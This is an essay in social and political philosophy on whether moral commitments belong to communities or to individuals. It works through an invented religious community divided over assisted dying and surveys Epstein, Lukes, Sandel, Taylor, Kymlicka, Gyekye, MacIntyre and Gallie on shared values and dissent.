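# Do moral commitments belong to communities or to individuals? Shared values and disagreement within groups

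## What the dispute is about

People often attribute moral views to groups, even when they know that some members disagree. They say that a church condemns divorce, that a nation values free speech, or that the medical profession opposes doctors taking part in executions. Philosophers and social scientists have long argued about what could make such statements true. Communitarians hold that some moral commitments belong to a community, or make sense only through one. Individualists hold that facts about individual members and their relations fully describe any commitments a community has.

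Suppose a religious community has 99 members, and its council of elders has issued an official teaching that condemns assisted dying, in which a doctor helps a gravely ill patient die at the patient's request. Thirty-three members accept the teaching and the elders' reasoning that deliberately ending an innocent life is always wrong and that assisted dying does exactly that. Another 33 agree that deliberately ending an innocent life is always wrong, but think that helping a dying patient who asks for help doesn't do that and is closer to stopping a treatment. The remaining 33 agree that assisted dying deliberately ends an innocent life, but think that doing so is sometimes right. So 66 of the 99 reject the teaching. They still attend services and raise their children in the community, and when a newspaper reports that the community condemns assisted dying, none of them writes in to correct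 it.

The summative account, on which a group holds a commitment when all or most of its members hold it, implies that the newspaper is wrong. If the newspaper is right, something other than the number of members who hold the commitment must make it so. The elders' authority may be enough, or the members may have what the philosopher Margaret Gilbert calls a joint commitment, one that people make together and that no one of them can cancel alone. An individualist can also accept that the elders' authority is enough, arguing that they have it only because the members treat them as having it, which is a fact about the members.

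### Three questions

The example raises at least three questions that people often treat as one: what the community's commitment consists of, what explains a particular member's moral views, and whose view deserves weight when someone has to decide.

The first question is about composition. If two worlds matched in every fact about every individual, past and present, including their beliefs, actions and relations to one another, could the community have its teaching in one world and lack it in the other? Someone who answers no accepts that social facts *supervene* on individual facts, meaning that the social facts cannot differ unless some individual fact differs too. This is the usual way to state ontological individualism, the thesis that social facts are nothing over and above facts about individuals and certain relations between them. In *What is Individualism in Social Ontology?*, the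 philosopher Brian Epstein (2014) reports that nearly everyone agrees with the thesis. He also points out that supervenience is a weak condition. It requires the two sets of facts to vary together, but does not specify which facts about the 99 members add up to a teaching.

Epstein himself thinks the thesis is false and distinguishes it from another that people confuse with it. Barack Obama was president because he was at least 35, had won a majority in the Electoral College and had taken the oath. Those facts *ground* his presidency. Other facts set the conditions for being president, which Epstein calls *anchoring*. In the invented community, the elders' decision might ground the fact that the teaching is official, while the members' long acceptance of the elders' right to decide anchors it. The distinction matters for disagreement because 66 people can help anchor a teaching they reject.

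The case against ontological individualism is that some social facts depend on things other than people. If the community's rule were that its teaching is whatever is written in the founder's manuscript, that teaching would depend partly on ink. Epstein had already argued in *Ontological individualism reconsidered* (2007) that the thesis, as philosophers now understand it, is false. In *Rescuing Ontological Individualism*, Francesco Guala (2022) replies that Epstein's later arguments from material facts require a very broad idea of what counts as a social fact, and that individualists are committed to something narrower. An individualist about moral commitments can probably accept the manuscript example, since the manuscript matters only because the members treat it as mattering. A commitment that didn't depend on what anyone thinks, does or has done would be a problem for that individualist.

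A separate dispute is about how to explain a person's moral commitments. Suppose Ruth, who belongs to the faction that agrees with the elders, condemns assisted dying. We could cite a social phenomenon, such as her upbringing in that community, or we could cite individuals, such as her mother, who argued her into it while they were nursing her grandfather. Philosophers of social science disagree about whether social explanations are indispensable, and about whether they can stand alone or always need detail about individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences*, most defenders of social explanations now want both kinds, and commonly do so without believing that social phenomena exist in their own right or that groups can bear moral responsibility.

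Suppose a hospital near the community is writing its policy on assisted dying and asks for the community's view. It could take the elders' answer, count the members' views, or ask each patient instead. This is the question of weight, and answering either of the other two questions does not answer it.

People combine the answers in different ways. The philosopher Will Kymlicka grants that things have worth for us to the extent that our culture gives them significance, which is a fairly communitarian view of where values come from. But he is an individualist about weight, because he holds that individuals must be free to examine and revise any of their ends. The opposite combination is just as coherent. A legislator might think that a church is only people and their dealings with one another, and still want the law to defer to its governing body on some matters. Someone else might hold that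 the 99-member community condemns assisted dying as a body, in a sense that no list of members' opinions captures, and still think the hospital should listen to the dissenters.

### Commitments, values, preferences and norms

A moral commitment is a lasting acceptance that something is right, wrong or worth caring about. It guides a person's conduct, and other people can hold the person to account for it. Ruth has a moral commitment about assisted dying, so if she quietly helped a friend arrange an assisted death, the others could fairly ask her to explain herself.

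A value is broader and vaguer than a commitment. It is something that a person or group treats as worth caring about, such as mercy or the sanctity of life. Two members of a community can share both values and still come to opposite commitments about assisted dying. A preference only ranks options. Ruth may prefer to die at home without thinking it wrong to choose a hospital. A social norm is a rule that people follow partly because they believe that others follow it and expect them to. For example, a community might have a norm against raising the subject of assisted dying at shared meals. The norm could last for years even if every member privately thought it silly, as long as each believed that the others cared about it.

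Many individualists count a norm as a fact about individuals, since it expresses people's beliefs about how they should act, while their opponents count norms as social phenomena. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such differences often lead the two sides to talk past each other. Some of the apparent disagreement about whether communities hold moral views is disagreement about whether to classify norms as individual or social.

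A community is a set of people linked by shared practices, institutions or identity. A demographic category is a set of people with a trait in common, such as being over 65. A dissenter is a member of a community who rejects a commitment attributed to it but remains a member. Nobody can dissent from the over-65s, because they have no teaching to reject and no way of adopting one. Pensioners who form a union and draw up a platform, however, have begun to turn a category into a community. The distinction also matters when researchers record where people live. In *against methodological individualism*, Peter Levine objects to treating a person's neighbourhood as a causal variable that can be assigned to that person.

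Communitarian writers define community more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* lists communities of place; communities of memory, such as nations, whose members are mostly strangers who share a morally significant history; and small face-to-face groups, such as families. It excludes golf clubs because belonging to one does not usually affect a person's sense of identity. Even so, the word remains vague. The political theorist Elizabeth Frazer complained that writers have often used it to justify hierarchy and to make conflict within a society look illegitimate. Her complaint applies to cases like the 99 members, where saying "the community believes" can leave out 66 of them.

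### Where the debate came from

The older of the two disputes behind the present one was about method in social science. In *Economy and Society* (1922), Max Weber accepted that people talk about states and associations as if they were persons with plans. But he argued that sociologists must treat these bodies as the results of what individuals do, because only individuals perform actions that an observer can understand from the actor's point of view. (Apologising for a cough is an action because the person means something by it, while the cough itself is only behaviour.) Weber's student Joseph Schumpeter had named this approach methodological individualism in 1908. Émile Durkheim, by contrast, had argued in the 1890s that social facts are caused by earlier social facts and should not be explained by the states of individual minds.

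According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, Weber called it "a tremendous misunderstanding" to suppose that an individualistic method implies individualistic values. Friedrich Hayek and Karl Popper nevertheless took up methodological individualism in the 1940s largely because they thought collectivist thinking led towards totalitarianism. Popper's former student J. W. N. Watkins then gave the doctrine a stricter form. He allowed that the level of employment could explain inflation, but considered this a "half-way" explanation. A "rock-bottom" explanation would derive inflation from the beliefs, dispositions, resources and relations of individuals.

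The best-known reply to Watkins is Steven Lukes's *Methodological Individualism Reconsidered* (1968). Lukes first separated the rule about explanation from other claims that people had mistaken for it, including the truism that society consists of people and the claims that only individuals are real and that society exists for the good of individuals. He then asked what counts as a fact about an individual, and arranged the candidates by how much society they presuppose. Brain states and aggression presuppose none, co-operation and esteem presuppose some social setting but no particular institution, and cashing a cheque presupposes banks.

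This leaves the individualist with an awkward choice. If rock-bottom explanations may use only facts like brain states, aggression or esteem, then most explanations that people ordinarily accept are ruled out, and nobody has shown how to replace them. If they may also use facts like cashing a cheque, they still rely on institutions, which have only been "swept under the carpet", as Lukes puts it. The same problem arises for the 99 members. "Ruth accepts what the elders teach" is a fact about Ruth, but it makes no sense unless there are elders with a recognised right to teach.

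Weber's version is less vulnerable than Watkins's because it makes no claim about what people's thoughts contain, so it can allow those thoughts to be about churches and banks. Lukes would answer that a rule this permissive is harmless but pointless. He seems to have the better argument about explanation. But an individualist can give up the rule about explanation and still maintain that facts about the elders' office depend wholly on facts about people, because Lukes's dilemma does not apply to that claim about composition.

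The word "communitarian" in its current philosophical sense comes from a later dispute over John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from an "original position" in which they did not know their own place in it. He described this as a way of seeing the human condition from the perspective of eternity. In the following years Alasdair MacIntyre, Michael Sandel, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer attacked the theory. Sandel argued that communal attachments partly make up the self that chooses, and Taylor argued that people find their moral bearings in a social world they did not invent. The four had no common programme, and it was others, usually critics, who called them communitarians. "I am not and never have been a communitarian", MacIntyre wrote in 1991. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Communitarianism*,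 Sandel prefers "republican", while Taylor and Walzer have identified themselves as liberals.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts these critics' arguments into methodological claims (moral reasoning depends on tradition and social setting), ontological claims (social ties help to make people who they are) and normative claims (community is worth having and protecting). The methodological claims here are about how to reason about justice, whereas Weber's were about how to explain events. The ontological claims are about what a person is, and people could be thoroughly social even if groups held no moral views. So the quarrel over Rawls bears mostly on explanation and weight, and only indirectly on what a community's commitment consists of.

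By the early 1990s, English-speaking philosophers had largely tired of arguing about the self, and the dispute moved into politics. The Singaporean politician Lee Kuan Yew said that Asians had "little doubt" that a society which puts its own interests before the individual's suited them better than American individualism. He was attributing a moral commitment to a whole continent, and many critics dismissed the claim as a way of justifying authoritarian rule.

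### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Conceptual argument can establish that if the 99-member community really does condemn assisted dying, the summative account is false. A defender of that account can reply that the elders condemn assisted dying but the community no longer does. Counting members can't settle this disagreement, because both sides already agree on the numbers. People also disagree about how much to rely on conceptual arguments. The economist Robert Sugden (2015), in *Ontology, methodological individualism, and the foundations of the social sciences*, rejects Epstein's practice of settling what social things are before social scientists start modelling them.

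Theorems bear on the dispute through aggregation rules, which turn many individual judgments or preferences into one collective result. A theorem can prove that no such rule meets a certain set of requirements, whether the group has 99 members or 99 million. It cannot show that a real council works under those requirements, or that a rule's result should be called the community's own commitment.

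A survey could find the three factions if people answered honestly. It could also compare how much opinions vary within the community with how much they differ between the community and its neighbours. Large differences between communities would not show that the communities had formed their members' views, since people also join groups that suit them and leave those that don't. Even if the survey found that two-thirds reject the teaching, the hospital would still need a moral premise about whose views should count before it could decide what to do.

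Experiments are better at identifying causes. A researcher can tell a random half of the members how many of the others privately reject the teaching, and tell the rest nothing. Any difference in what the two halves then say in public, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the information. This is good evidence about what keeps dissenters quiet in the short term, but much weaker evidence about how Ruth came to her views over forty years. A field researcher who lived with the community could observe whether members who privately reject the teaching still hold one another to it, which neither a questionnaire nor a short experiment captures well. Holding one another to a teaching comes close to the definition of a commitment. But the field researcher sees only one community, with its elders and its teaching in place, and can only guess what the members would think without them.

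Researchers can now also gather evidence from AI systems. They can ask a language model to predict Ruth's answers from her community membership alone, then again with some of her earlier answers added. The difference in accuracy suggests how much her membership fails to predict, though a poor prediction may reflect thin or stereotyped training data more than variety among the members. Developers who train a model on people's conflicting judgments must also choose a rule for combining them. Comparing models trained under different rules can show which factions each rule disadvantages, but not whether the disadvantage is justified.

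## The argument that communities constitute our values, and the individualist reply

The critics of *A Theory of Justice* began with a claim about what a person is. Michael Sandel read Rawls as picturing a self that exists before its aims and then picks among them. In a 1996 lecture, Sandel called it an "independent self, unencumbered by moral or communal ties it has not chosen". He thought no actual person was like that. We think of ourselves, he had written in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), "as members of this family or community or nation or people", and we mostly pick up these ties as we grow up, without choosing them. His argument has roughly this form:

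1. Anyone who chooses all her attachments must already be someone in particular before she has any.
2. Some attachments, such as those to a family, a people or a faith, help to make a person who she is.
3. So nobody is there beforehand to choose those attachments. A person discovers them by reflecting on her history and her place in it.
4. So a theory of justice that treats people first of all as choosers of their own ends misdescribes them.

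Ruth fits the description well. She grew up attending services in her parents' religion, rather than comparing religions at eighteen and choosing theirs. When her grandfather was dying, she already thought about his death as a member of that community.

The argument's success depends largely on what "make a person who she is" means in the second step. If it means that Ruth would be someone else without her faith, the third step follows. But it would also mean that a woman who leaves the community at forty is not the person her parents raised, which hardly anyone believes. If it means only that her faith is central to how she understands herself, the second step is plausible, but she could come to understand herself differently. Sandel needs a meaning between these two, and it is hard to say exactly what that would be.

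It is also doubtful that Rawls held the view under attack. Sandel thought that Rawls kept people in the original position ignorant of their own ideas of the good life because he believed in an unencumbered self. A reviewer in the Mises Review replies that the original position doesn't depend on this belief. Similarly, a teacher can mark her son's exam as if he were a stranger without denying that he is her son.

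### Revising what one did not choose

Will Kymlicka and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accept that people acquire many of their ends without choosing them, but argue that what matters is being able to question those ends later. In Kymlicka's words, "no end or goal is exempt from possible re-examination". For example, a woman's upbringing may have given her an oppressive idea of what a good wife and mother is. Although she didn't choose this idea and may hold it deeply, she still has a strong interest in being able to ask whether it is right, and it would be unjust to stop her from changing her plans.

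Communitarians objected that liberals overrate choice. Nobody chooses to love their parents, and a marriage would not last long if the couple kept reconsidering whether to trust each other. Kymlicka (1988), in *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, agrees. He thinks it perverse to suppose that we should decide afresh each morning what sort of person to be. In his view, someone who marries twenty times doesn't lead a better life than someone who never has reason to revise their first choice. He writes a book because there are things worth saying, and freedom is valuable because it allows him to say them. He claims only that people must be able to re-examine an end if something seems wrong with it.

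Communitarians can reply that some attachments are beyond revision. Daniel Bell, one of the few theorists who call themselves communitarians, develops this reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A single attachment that a person could not give up without serious psychological harm would refute the claim that every end is open to revision. A psychoanalyst might say that some people can't shed their attachment to their mother, an anthropologist that an Inuit man from Canada's far north can't suddenly decide to stop being Inuit, and a gay activist that gay people can't repress their sexuality and shouldn't try. Someone who did lose such an attachment might become too disoriented to take a stand on much that matters.

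The examples are plausible, but they don't all help the communitarian. Devotion to one's mother is devotion to one person. A gay man can't shed his sexuality, and in a church that condemns homosexuality, it sets him against the church's teaching. The Inuit case comes closest, but it concerns belonging, and people who belong to the same community disagree about right and wrong. In the invented community, 66 of the 99 members have rejected the elders' teaching without leaving. Leaving might break them, but rejecting the teaching evidently didn't. To show that someone can't revise a moral commitment, a communitarian would have to show that she can't live without it, which is much harder than showing that she can't live without the community.

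### Taylor on atomism and strong evaluation

Charles Taylor's essay "Atomism" (1979) argues from rights to an obligation to society. Its target was the libertarian Robert Nozick, who took individual rights as his starting point and treated obligations to society as something that needed a separate justification. Taylor tried to show that nobody can consistently begin there:

1. People who say that individuals have a right to choose how to live say so because they value a human capacity, autonomy.
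2. Anyone who values autonomy enough to base rights on it must also think that people ought to develop it, in themselves and in others.
3. Most people can develop it only in a certain kind of society.
4. So anyone who asserts the right also has an obligation to belong to such a society and to support it.

A libertarian could resist the second step by arguing that we can forbid people to burn paintings without requiring anyone to paint. But most liberals don't need to resist it. Rawls examined the social and psychological conditions in which people come to care about justice in the third part of *A Theory of Justice*, which few readers reached. Bell concludes that the charge of atomism did not succeed against him.

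If Taylor's argument succeeds, each individual has a duty to maintain the conditions in which individuals can become autonomous, but it doesn't follow that the society itself holds a moral view. A society that provided those conditions would teach its members to make up their own minds, so it would probably have plenty of dissenters.

Taylor's account of *strong evaluation* is about the content of people's values. In strong evaluation, people measure their wants and conduct against goods that they think have a claim on them whether they want them or not. A preference for tea over coffee is different, because nothing would be lost if it changed. In *Sources of the Self* (1989), Taylor describes a person's identity as "the horizon within which I am capable of taking a stand". A woman who thinks of herself as a mother or a socialist wants to know how well she is doing as one. To judge that,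 she needs some idea of what a good mother or socialist is, and she learned that idea from other people.

Taylor compares a person without such a framework to a traveller who asks the way to Mont Tremblant, a mountain in Quebec. A local man blindfolds him, drives him there and leaves him at the foot. The traveller has arrived, but he does not know where he is in relation to anywhere else. Taylor concludes that no one invents their own moral outlook from nothing, and that anyone who lacked a framework would be deeply disturbed.

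Kymlicka had already granted most of this. He answers that individuals choose among the options their culture supplies. Ruth's community recognises some ways of living as good, and she decides which of them to follow. A communitarian can reply that she also got her standards for deciding from the community. That is true at the start, but standards can also come from elsewhere. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues that people can fully evaluate their values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. If so, a single culture can give a person her options without giving her everything she needs to judge them.

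Neera Badhwar (1996), in *Moral Agency, Commitment, and Impartiality*, points out that everyone belongs to several communities, and that communitarians usually treat the political community as the one with moral authority. She thinks their own premises don't justify this. If our values matter because we acquired them in particular settings, then families, friendships and churches have at least as good a claim to moral authority as the state.

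Badhwar also argues that commitment has an impartial side. If Ruth values nursing her grandfather because of its human importance, to be consistent she must accept that other people's attachments matter in the same way. She could therefore criticise her community on the basis of a commitment she learned there, even if nobody in the community had ever made that criticism. Sandel had warned that stepping back from one's deepest ties makes a person shallow, but on Badhwar's account Ruth could make her criticism without stepping back from hers.

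### Goods that are irreducibly social

Taylor has a more ambitious argument, in an essay called "Irreducibly Social Goods", that the value of some things can't be broken down into benefits to separate individuals. Andrej Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, reconstructs it in detail. The argument begins with a contrast. National defence protects everyone in a country at once, and nobody can buy it alone. But its value is still only the value of the protection that each person gets. Taylor calls such a good decomposable, and he thinks that culture and language are different:

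1. People can act, choose and value things only against a background of shared meanings.
2. That background is not a sum of individual contributions. A sentence means something only because a language already exists, so the language can't simply be the total of the sentences that people have spoken.
3. If we value human agency, we must value what it cannot exist without.
4. So we must value the culture that provides the background, and its value does not reduce to a sum of goods for separate individuals.

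The third step is stronger than it looks, because Taylor also denies that culture is merely a tool, as a road is a tool for getting to market. A different road could lead to the same market, but he thinks nothing could replace shared meanings. We can imagine a way round the shortage of workers that kept Neolithic villagers from building the pyramids, but not a way round the need for shared meanings. According to Rothfork, in *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments (1995) Notes, Questions & Answers*, Taylor thinks the same of music, sport and physics. People learn what these are worth only by spending years on them, which changes what they want, so nobody could first specify the benefit and then look for another way to get it.

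The political theorist Chandran Kukathas objects that people enjoy goods individually, so every good must ultimately be good for some individual. Keba thinks this objection doesn't apply to Taylor, who never claimed that a group could benefit while its members did not. Taylor claims that some things are valuable for *us*, and that we can't understand their value by looking at you and me separately. For example, part of what each friend values in a friendship is that the other values it too.

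Keba's own objection is that culture makes agency possible, but other things make culture possible, and Taylor's argument leaves them out. People in one culture treat death as a release and people in another as a defeat, but people in every culture are interpreting the same biological event, which limits how they can understand it. If whatever agency depends on is a good, then brute natural facts such as sunlight should count as goods just as the French language does, and Taylor has no principled reason to single out culture. Culture can still be valuable even if it depends on something else, but the objection suggests that Taylor's argument proves too much.

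Another problem is that Taylor uses the argument to support political autonomy for Quebec, although its premises show only that people need some culture. *Collective rights in multination states* (2004) makes the related point that liberal principles can take concrete form only within a particular society, with its own language, history and institutions. That is true, but it doesn't follow that each person needs the particular society in which she was born, since emigrants learn new languages. Kymlicka defends minority cultures without appealing to a special kind of social good. As Callan (2016) explains, he holds that a secure culture works as what Rawls called a primary good, because it helps people to choose and revise their ends. This is a strong reason to protect a culture, based entirely on what individuals need.

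Of these arguments, Taylor's comes closest to the question of what a community's commitment consists of. If the value of a shared practice isn't a sum of separate benefits, perhaps a shared moral view isn't a sum of separate opinions. An individualist can accept this, since two friends' knowledge that they both value their friendship is a relation between individuals. A language is also more than a collection of sentences, but it couldn't have been different unless its speakers, past or present, had been different in some way. Taylor's argument refutes the view that we can describe a community by interviewing its members separately and adding up their answers. Ontological individualism survives because supervenience doesn't require such a description to be possible.

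### Menkiti and Gyekye on persons

African philosophers have had a parallel debate, and one side gives the community an even larger role than Sandel or Taylor did. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, writing in 1984, started from John Mbiti's formula "I am, because we are; and since we are, therefore I am". He claimed that in African thought the community makes someone a person. People acquire personhood over time, by taking part in communal life and meeting the obligations of their position, and they can fail to acquire it. *Communitarianism in African Thought* reports that he called this a "maximal" view of the person, in contrast to Western definitions that require only a soul, reason, will or memory.

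The idea has some support in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person* reports that Kenneth Kaunda, Zambia's first president, praised Margaret Thatcher as "truly a person", meaning it as a compliment on what she had achieved. Menkiti also cited as evidence that English speakers often call a baby "it", and that African communities mourn the old with elaborate ritual but bury children with little ceremony.

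The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, rejects both pieces of Menkiti's evidence. He is surprised that anyone would draw conclusions about African thought from English pronouns. Akan speakers use one pronoun for men, women, babies and dogs, so by Menkiti's reasoning even the oldest man in the village would not be a person. Akan people give grand funerals to those who did a lot for the community, and many old people get simple ones. They restrain their grief for a dead child for other reasons, such as a belief that too much mourning will make the mother infertile.

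Akan speakers do say of a cruel or selfish man that "he is not a person". Gyekye thinks this remark supports him. It would be pointless to say it of a tree, because it is a reproach, and it makes sense only if the man is already a person and therefore ought to behave better. In his view, people can fail to achieve social status or good character, but not personhood.

Gyekye is still a communitarian. He argues that a human being can't develop without other people, whereas a tree can grow alone in an empty field. He therefore finds the comparison defective in the Akan maxim that one tree doesn't make a forest, which might suggest that a community is just a number of individuals. He also holds that the cultural community is prior to the individual, because it provides the values and goals from which she chooses. But people are by nature more than members of a community. They can reason, judge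 right and wrong, and choose, and the community "discovers and nurtures" these capacities without creating them. So the community only partly constitutes the person, who can stand back from its values and affirm, amend or reject them. When communities replace old values with new ones, Gyekye attributes the change to individuals who judged the old ones inadequate.

He calls his position moderate communitarianism. He fears that the alternative, which he associates with leaders such as Kwame Nkrumah and Léopold Senghor, would give the community an "all-engulfing moral authority" over its members' lives. These leaders presented socialism as the heir of traditional African communal life and seemed to leave little room for individual rights.

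Menkiti and Gyekye disagree partly because they use "person" differently. Menkiti mostly means someone who has reached moral maturity, and Gyekye means a being with the capacity to reach it. People could need a community's recognition to reach moral maturity and still have the capacity for it from birth. Philosophers who hold communal theories of persons can also disagree about who counts as one. In *Who gets a place in Person-Space?*, Simon Beck and Oritsegbubemi Oyowe compare Menkiti with the American philosopher Marya Schechtman, who also thinks that being a person involves being seen as one by others. Schechtman uses the idea to include infants and people with severe mental disabilities, whereas Menkiti thinks that infants have yet to become persons.

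The choice between the two views could matter a great deal to dissenters. If people become full persons by meeting obligations that the community defines, a member who rejects one of those obligations may seem to fall short as a person. On Gyekye's view, she is exercising a capacity that every person has when she rejects it.

### Where a value comes from and who holds it

Even if the communitarians are right that Ruth got all her moral concepts from her community, it doesn't follow that the community holds the commitment she ended up with. A child who learns English from her parents can use it to say things they would never say.

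Members of the three factions in the invented community grew up with the same elders and the same services. Those who compare assisted dying to stopping a treatment learned the principle about innocent life from the same people as Ruth did. If a social origin were enough to make a commitment the community's own, the community would hold all three positions, two of which contradict its official teaching. Something else has to make the official teaching the community's own, such as the elders' authority or a joint commitment, and neither Sandel's argument nor Taylor's provides it.

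A communitarian could say that nothing belongs to the community except the background concepts that all three factions use when they argue. This position is reasonable and fits Taylor's comparison with language. But the newspaper reported that the community condemns assisted dying, which is a much stronger claim than that its members share the concept of an innocent life.

The individualist's argument from revision has a similar weakness, because groups can revise their commitments too. If the elders met next year and withdrew the teaching, nobody would conclude that it had been a collection of private opinions. Ruth's ability to change her mind doesn't settle whether the commitment is hers or the group's. If she and the others have made a joint commitment, it will stand even if she changes her mind, because she can't cancel it alone. And some attachments that people can't revise are still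 deeply personal, like a son's devotion to his mother. Revisability does show that we can't infer a member's views from the community in which she grew up.

Bell thinks liberals were wrong to believe that they needed an unassailable theory of the self to justify liberal politics, and communitarians were wrong to believe that refuting the theory would defeat the politics. Even if the philosophical case for reflective choice were "rotten to the core", he writes, there would be practical reasons to keep liberal rights, since they often contribute to security, political stability and economic modernisation. Richard Dagger (1999), in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, warns that Sandel risks undermining his own position, because his attack on the unencumbered self threatens some of the liberal principles he relies on.

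Bell seems right that the politics doesn't follow from the theory of the self alone, since explaining where people's values come from doesn't settle how much weight to give them. But his practical reasons for rights depend on the facts. If rights made some country less stable, stability would no longer be a reason to support them there, so a liberal who wants dissenters to have rights regardless still needs an argument like Kymlicka's.

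Bell finds one real difference left between the two sides. Both can agree that people have an interest in a decent communal life and in choosing freely how to live. When these interests conflict, communitarians deny that free choice automatically takes priority, and they are more inclined to favour the community. Bell doesn't think anyone can resolve such conflicts in the abstract. The answer depends on how far liberal policies threaten communal life in a given place, and on whether a government could do anything about it.

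## How a shared moral tradition can contain disagreement

People who disagree about whether something is right may still argue in the same terms, cite the same books and admire the same people. The three factions in the 99-member community, for example, can follow one another's arguments about assisted dying. Several philosophers have tried to say what such people have in common, and how much they can disagree before they no longer share it.

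### The terms of a dispute

Charles Taylor's essay *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971) criticises how political scientists of the time studied political culture. They treated it as a pattern of individual attitudes, which they could measure by asking people whether they agreed with statements. Taylor thought this left out what he called *intersubjective meanings*, the ideas and norms without which a practice would not exist.

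Taylor's main example is negotiation. The two sides bring their own goals, beliefs and resentments. But their society must already have the idea of negotiating, with its distinctions between making an offer and breaking off talks, or between good faith and bad, before they can negotiate. Taylor contrasts this with the traditional Japanese village, which placed a high value on unanimous decisions. If two parties there had openly pursued opposed aims and each had pressed for the best terms, the villagers would have thought their consensus had collapsed. They didn't disapprove of our kind of bargaining, because they had no such practice.

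Taylor uses "consensus" to mean a convergence of beliefs. He argues that a society can have very little consensus and still be rich in intersubjective meanings. Some of the worst conflicts even depend on these meanings. He thinks the Reformation and the American Civil War were so bitter because each side fully understood the other.

Some societies also have what he calls *common meanings*. In Quebec, for example, everyone in public debate refers to the survival of a French-speaking people, and everyone knows that the others do too. A widespread preference for one kind of face would not be a common meaning if only market researchers knew about it. A common meaning can survive deep division. In 1971, Americans on all sides appealed to freedom but fought over what it required.

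In the invented community, the intersubjective meanings would include the difference between an official teaching and an elder's private opinion. A member can dissent from an official teaching only if she understands that difference. Care for the dying could be a common meaning if the members all appeal to it and know that the others do, however much their conclusions about assisted dying differ.

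Taylor admits that people can dispute any description of these meanings, and that no survey answer or observed behaviour will settle the dispute. This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know what a community really means. People can also share terms without sharing a commitment, as two chess players share all the rules while each wants the other to lose. Taylor can reply that some norms come with the practice. Anyone who negotiates is answerable for bad faith, whatever else they believe. Such norms give a group a few moral commitments it can't easily do without, but they are mostly about how to conduct a dispute.

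### MacIntyre on tradition as argument

Alasdair MacIntyre thought that disagreement helps keep a tradition alive. In a passage of *After Virtue* (1981) that appears in Waggish's *Alasdair MacIntyre on Tradition*, he wrote that a tradition in good order is always partly an argument about the goods that give it its purpose. The people who work in a hospital, for example, keep arguing about what good medicine is. As he put it, "Traditions, when vital, embody continuities of conflict." He called a tradition without such conflict Burkean, after Edmund Burke, an eighteenth-century defender of inherited custom, and thought it was dying or already dead.

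MacIntyre later defined a tradition as an argument extended through time. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) explains that the participants accept certain texts and voices as authoritative, which gives them a starting point and something to reason with. As they argue, they define and redefine their fundamental agreements. So they share these authorities and a history of arguing about them, but can disagree about what the authorities require.

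Suppose the founder of the 99-member community left a manuscript about caring for the dying. Ruth thinks it forbids assisted dying, while her neighbour thinks it allows it. On MacIntyre's view, they belong to the same tradition as long as both feel obliged to reconcile their opinions with the manuscript and with earlier elders' interpretations of it. The current elders' teaching is then one stage in a long argument, and a later council could decide that they misread the founder.

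According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ideal community in *After Virtue* is small, and its members take on given roles and endorse its way of life without reflection. This description is hard to reconcile with the passage about conflict. The passage is more useful here because a community of unreflective people would have no dissenters to explain.

A harder problem is who decides which voices have authority. If taking part in the argument requires accepting the elders' authority, the elders can exclude their critics by definition, however well those critics know the manuscript. Elizabeth Frazer's complaint that talk of community can make conflict look illegitimate also applies here. MacIntyre partly answers the problem by allowing that a tradition's fundamental agreements can be revised, and that a tradition can fail, in which case it may be rational to convert to another.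 This helps a dissenter who reasons her way out of the community more than one who wants to stay but thinks the elders have no special right to teach.

### Gallie and the quarrel over an inheritance

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) asked how people could argue endlessly about a word without simply talking past one another. He imagined a sport a little like skittles in which each team bowls in its own style. One relies on speed, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. The sport has no points or judges, and the champions are whichever team plays best. Each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to persuade everyone else.

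Gallie thought that people use the concepts of art, democracy and social justice in much the same way, and that the phrase "a Christian life" fits his account best of all. He set out seven conditions:

1. The concept expresses approval of some achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most.
4. What counts as achieving it can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
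5. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the concept, and defends its own use against theirs.
6. All sides derive their use from an original exemplar whose authority they accept.
7. It is plausible that the competition between them helps to sustain or improve on what the exemplar achieved.

The sixth condition answers the objection that the rivals may be using one word for two different things. Gallie raised this objection himself, and Ernest Gellner and John Gray later pressed it. Fast bowling and straight bowling are different skills, so the supporters could end their dispute by giving them different names. Gallie answers that all the teams learned the game by imitating the same earlier players, and each claims to be carrying on what those players did.

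In *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, Evnine (2014) makes this condition central to the theory. He thinks the rivals are fighting over who is the rightful heir to a tradition. The Christian right and the Christian left in the United States could adopt different names, but neither will, because "they are fighting over who gets to keep the family silver". He compares them to the two William Rikers in an episode of *Star Trek*, created when a transporter accident duplicated one man. A philosopher may be able to show that each is continuous with the original Riker, but the two men still have to decide who gets his trombone.

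Suppose the founder of the invented community was a nurse who sat with the dying, refused to hasten any death and never pressed treatment on people who no longer wanted it. Ruth's faction thinks her refusal to hasten death matters most. The members who compare assisted dying to stopping a treatment emphasise her willingness to let people die. Those who think it is sometimes right to end an innocent life believe she cared more about mercy than about rules. All of them want to live as she did. This may be one reason the dissenters stay, since leaving would mean giving up her legacy to people they think have misunderstood her.

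Gallie also explains why such people bother to argue. A fine performance by one team might convert a wavering supporter of another. Loyal supporters won't switch, but they may recognise that the performance was impressive and that their own team needs to respond. In the same way, a newly discovered letter from the founder could change a few members' minds and trouble many more without ending the dispute.

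The seventh condition is the least convincing. Evnine points out that Christians have burned and tortured one another over their inheritance, and he doubts that people can fight sincerely while believing the fight is good for the tradition. Gallie conceded that competition might do too much harm. He also considered the worry that people who learn that a dispute can't end will decide "to damn the heretics". But the theory can explain disagreement without this condition, because a shared exemplar can keep people arguing even if the argument does them no good.

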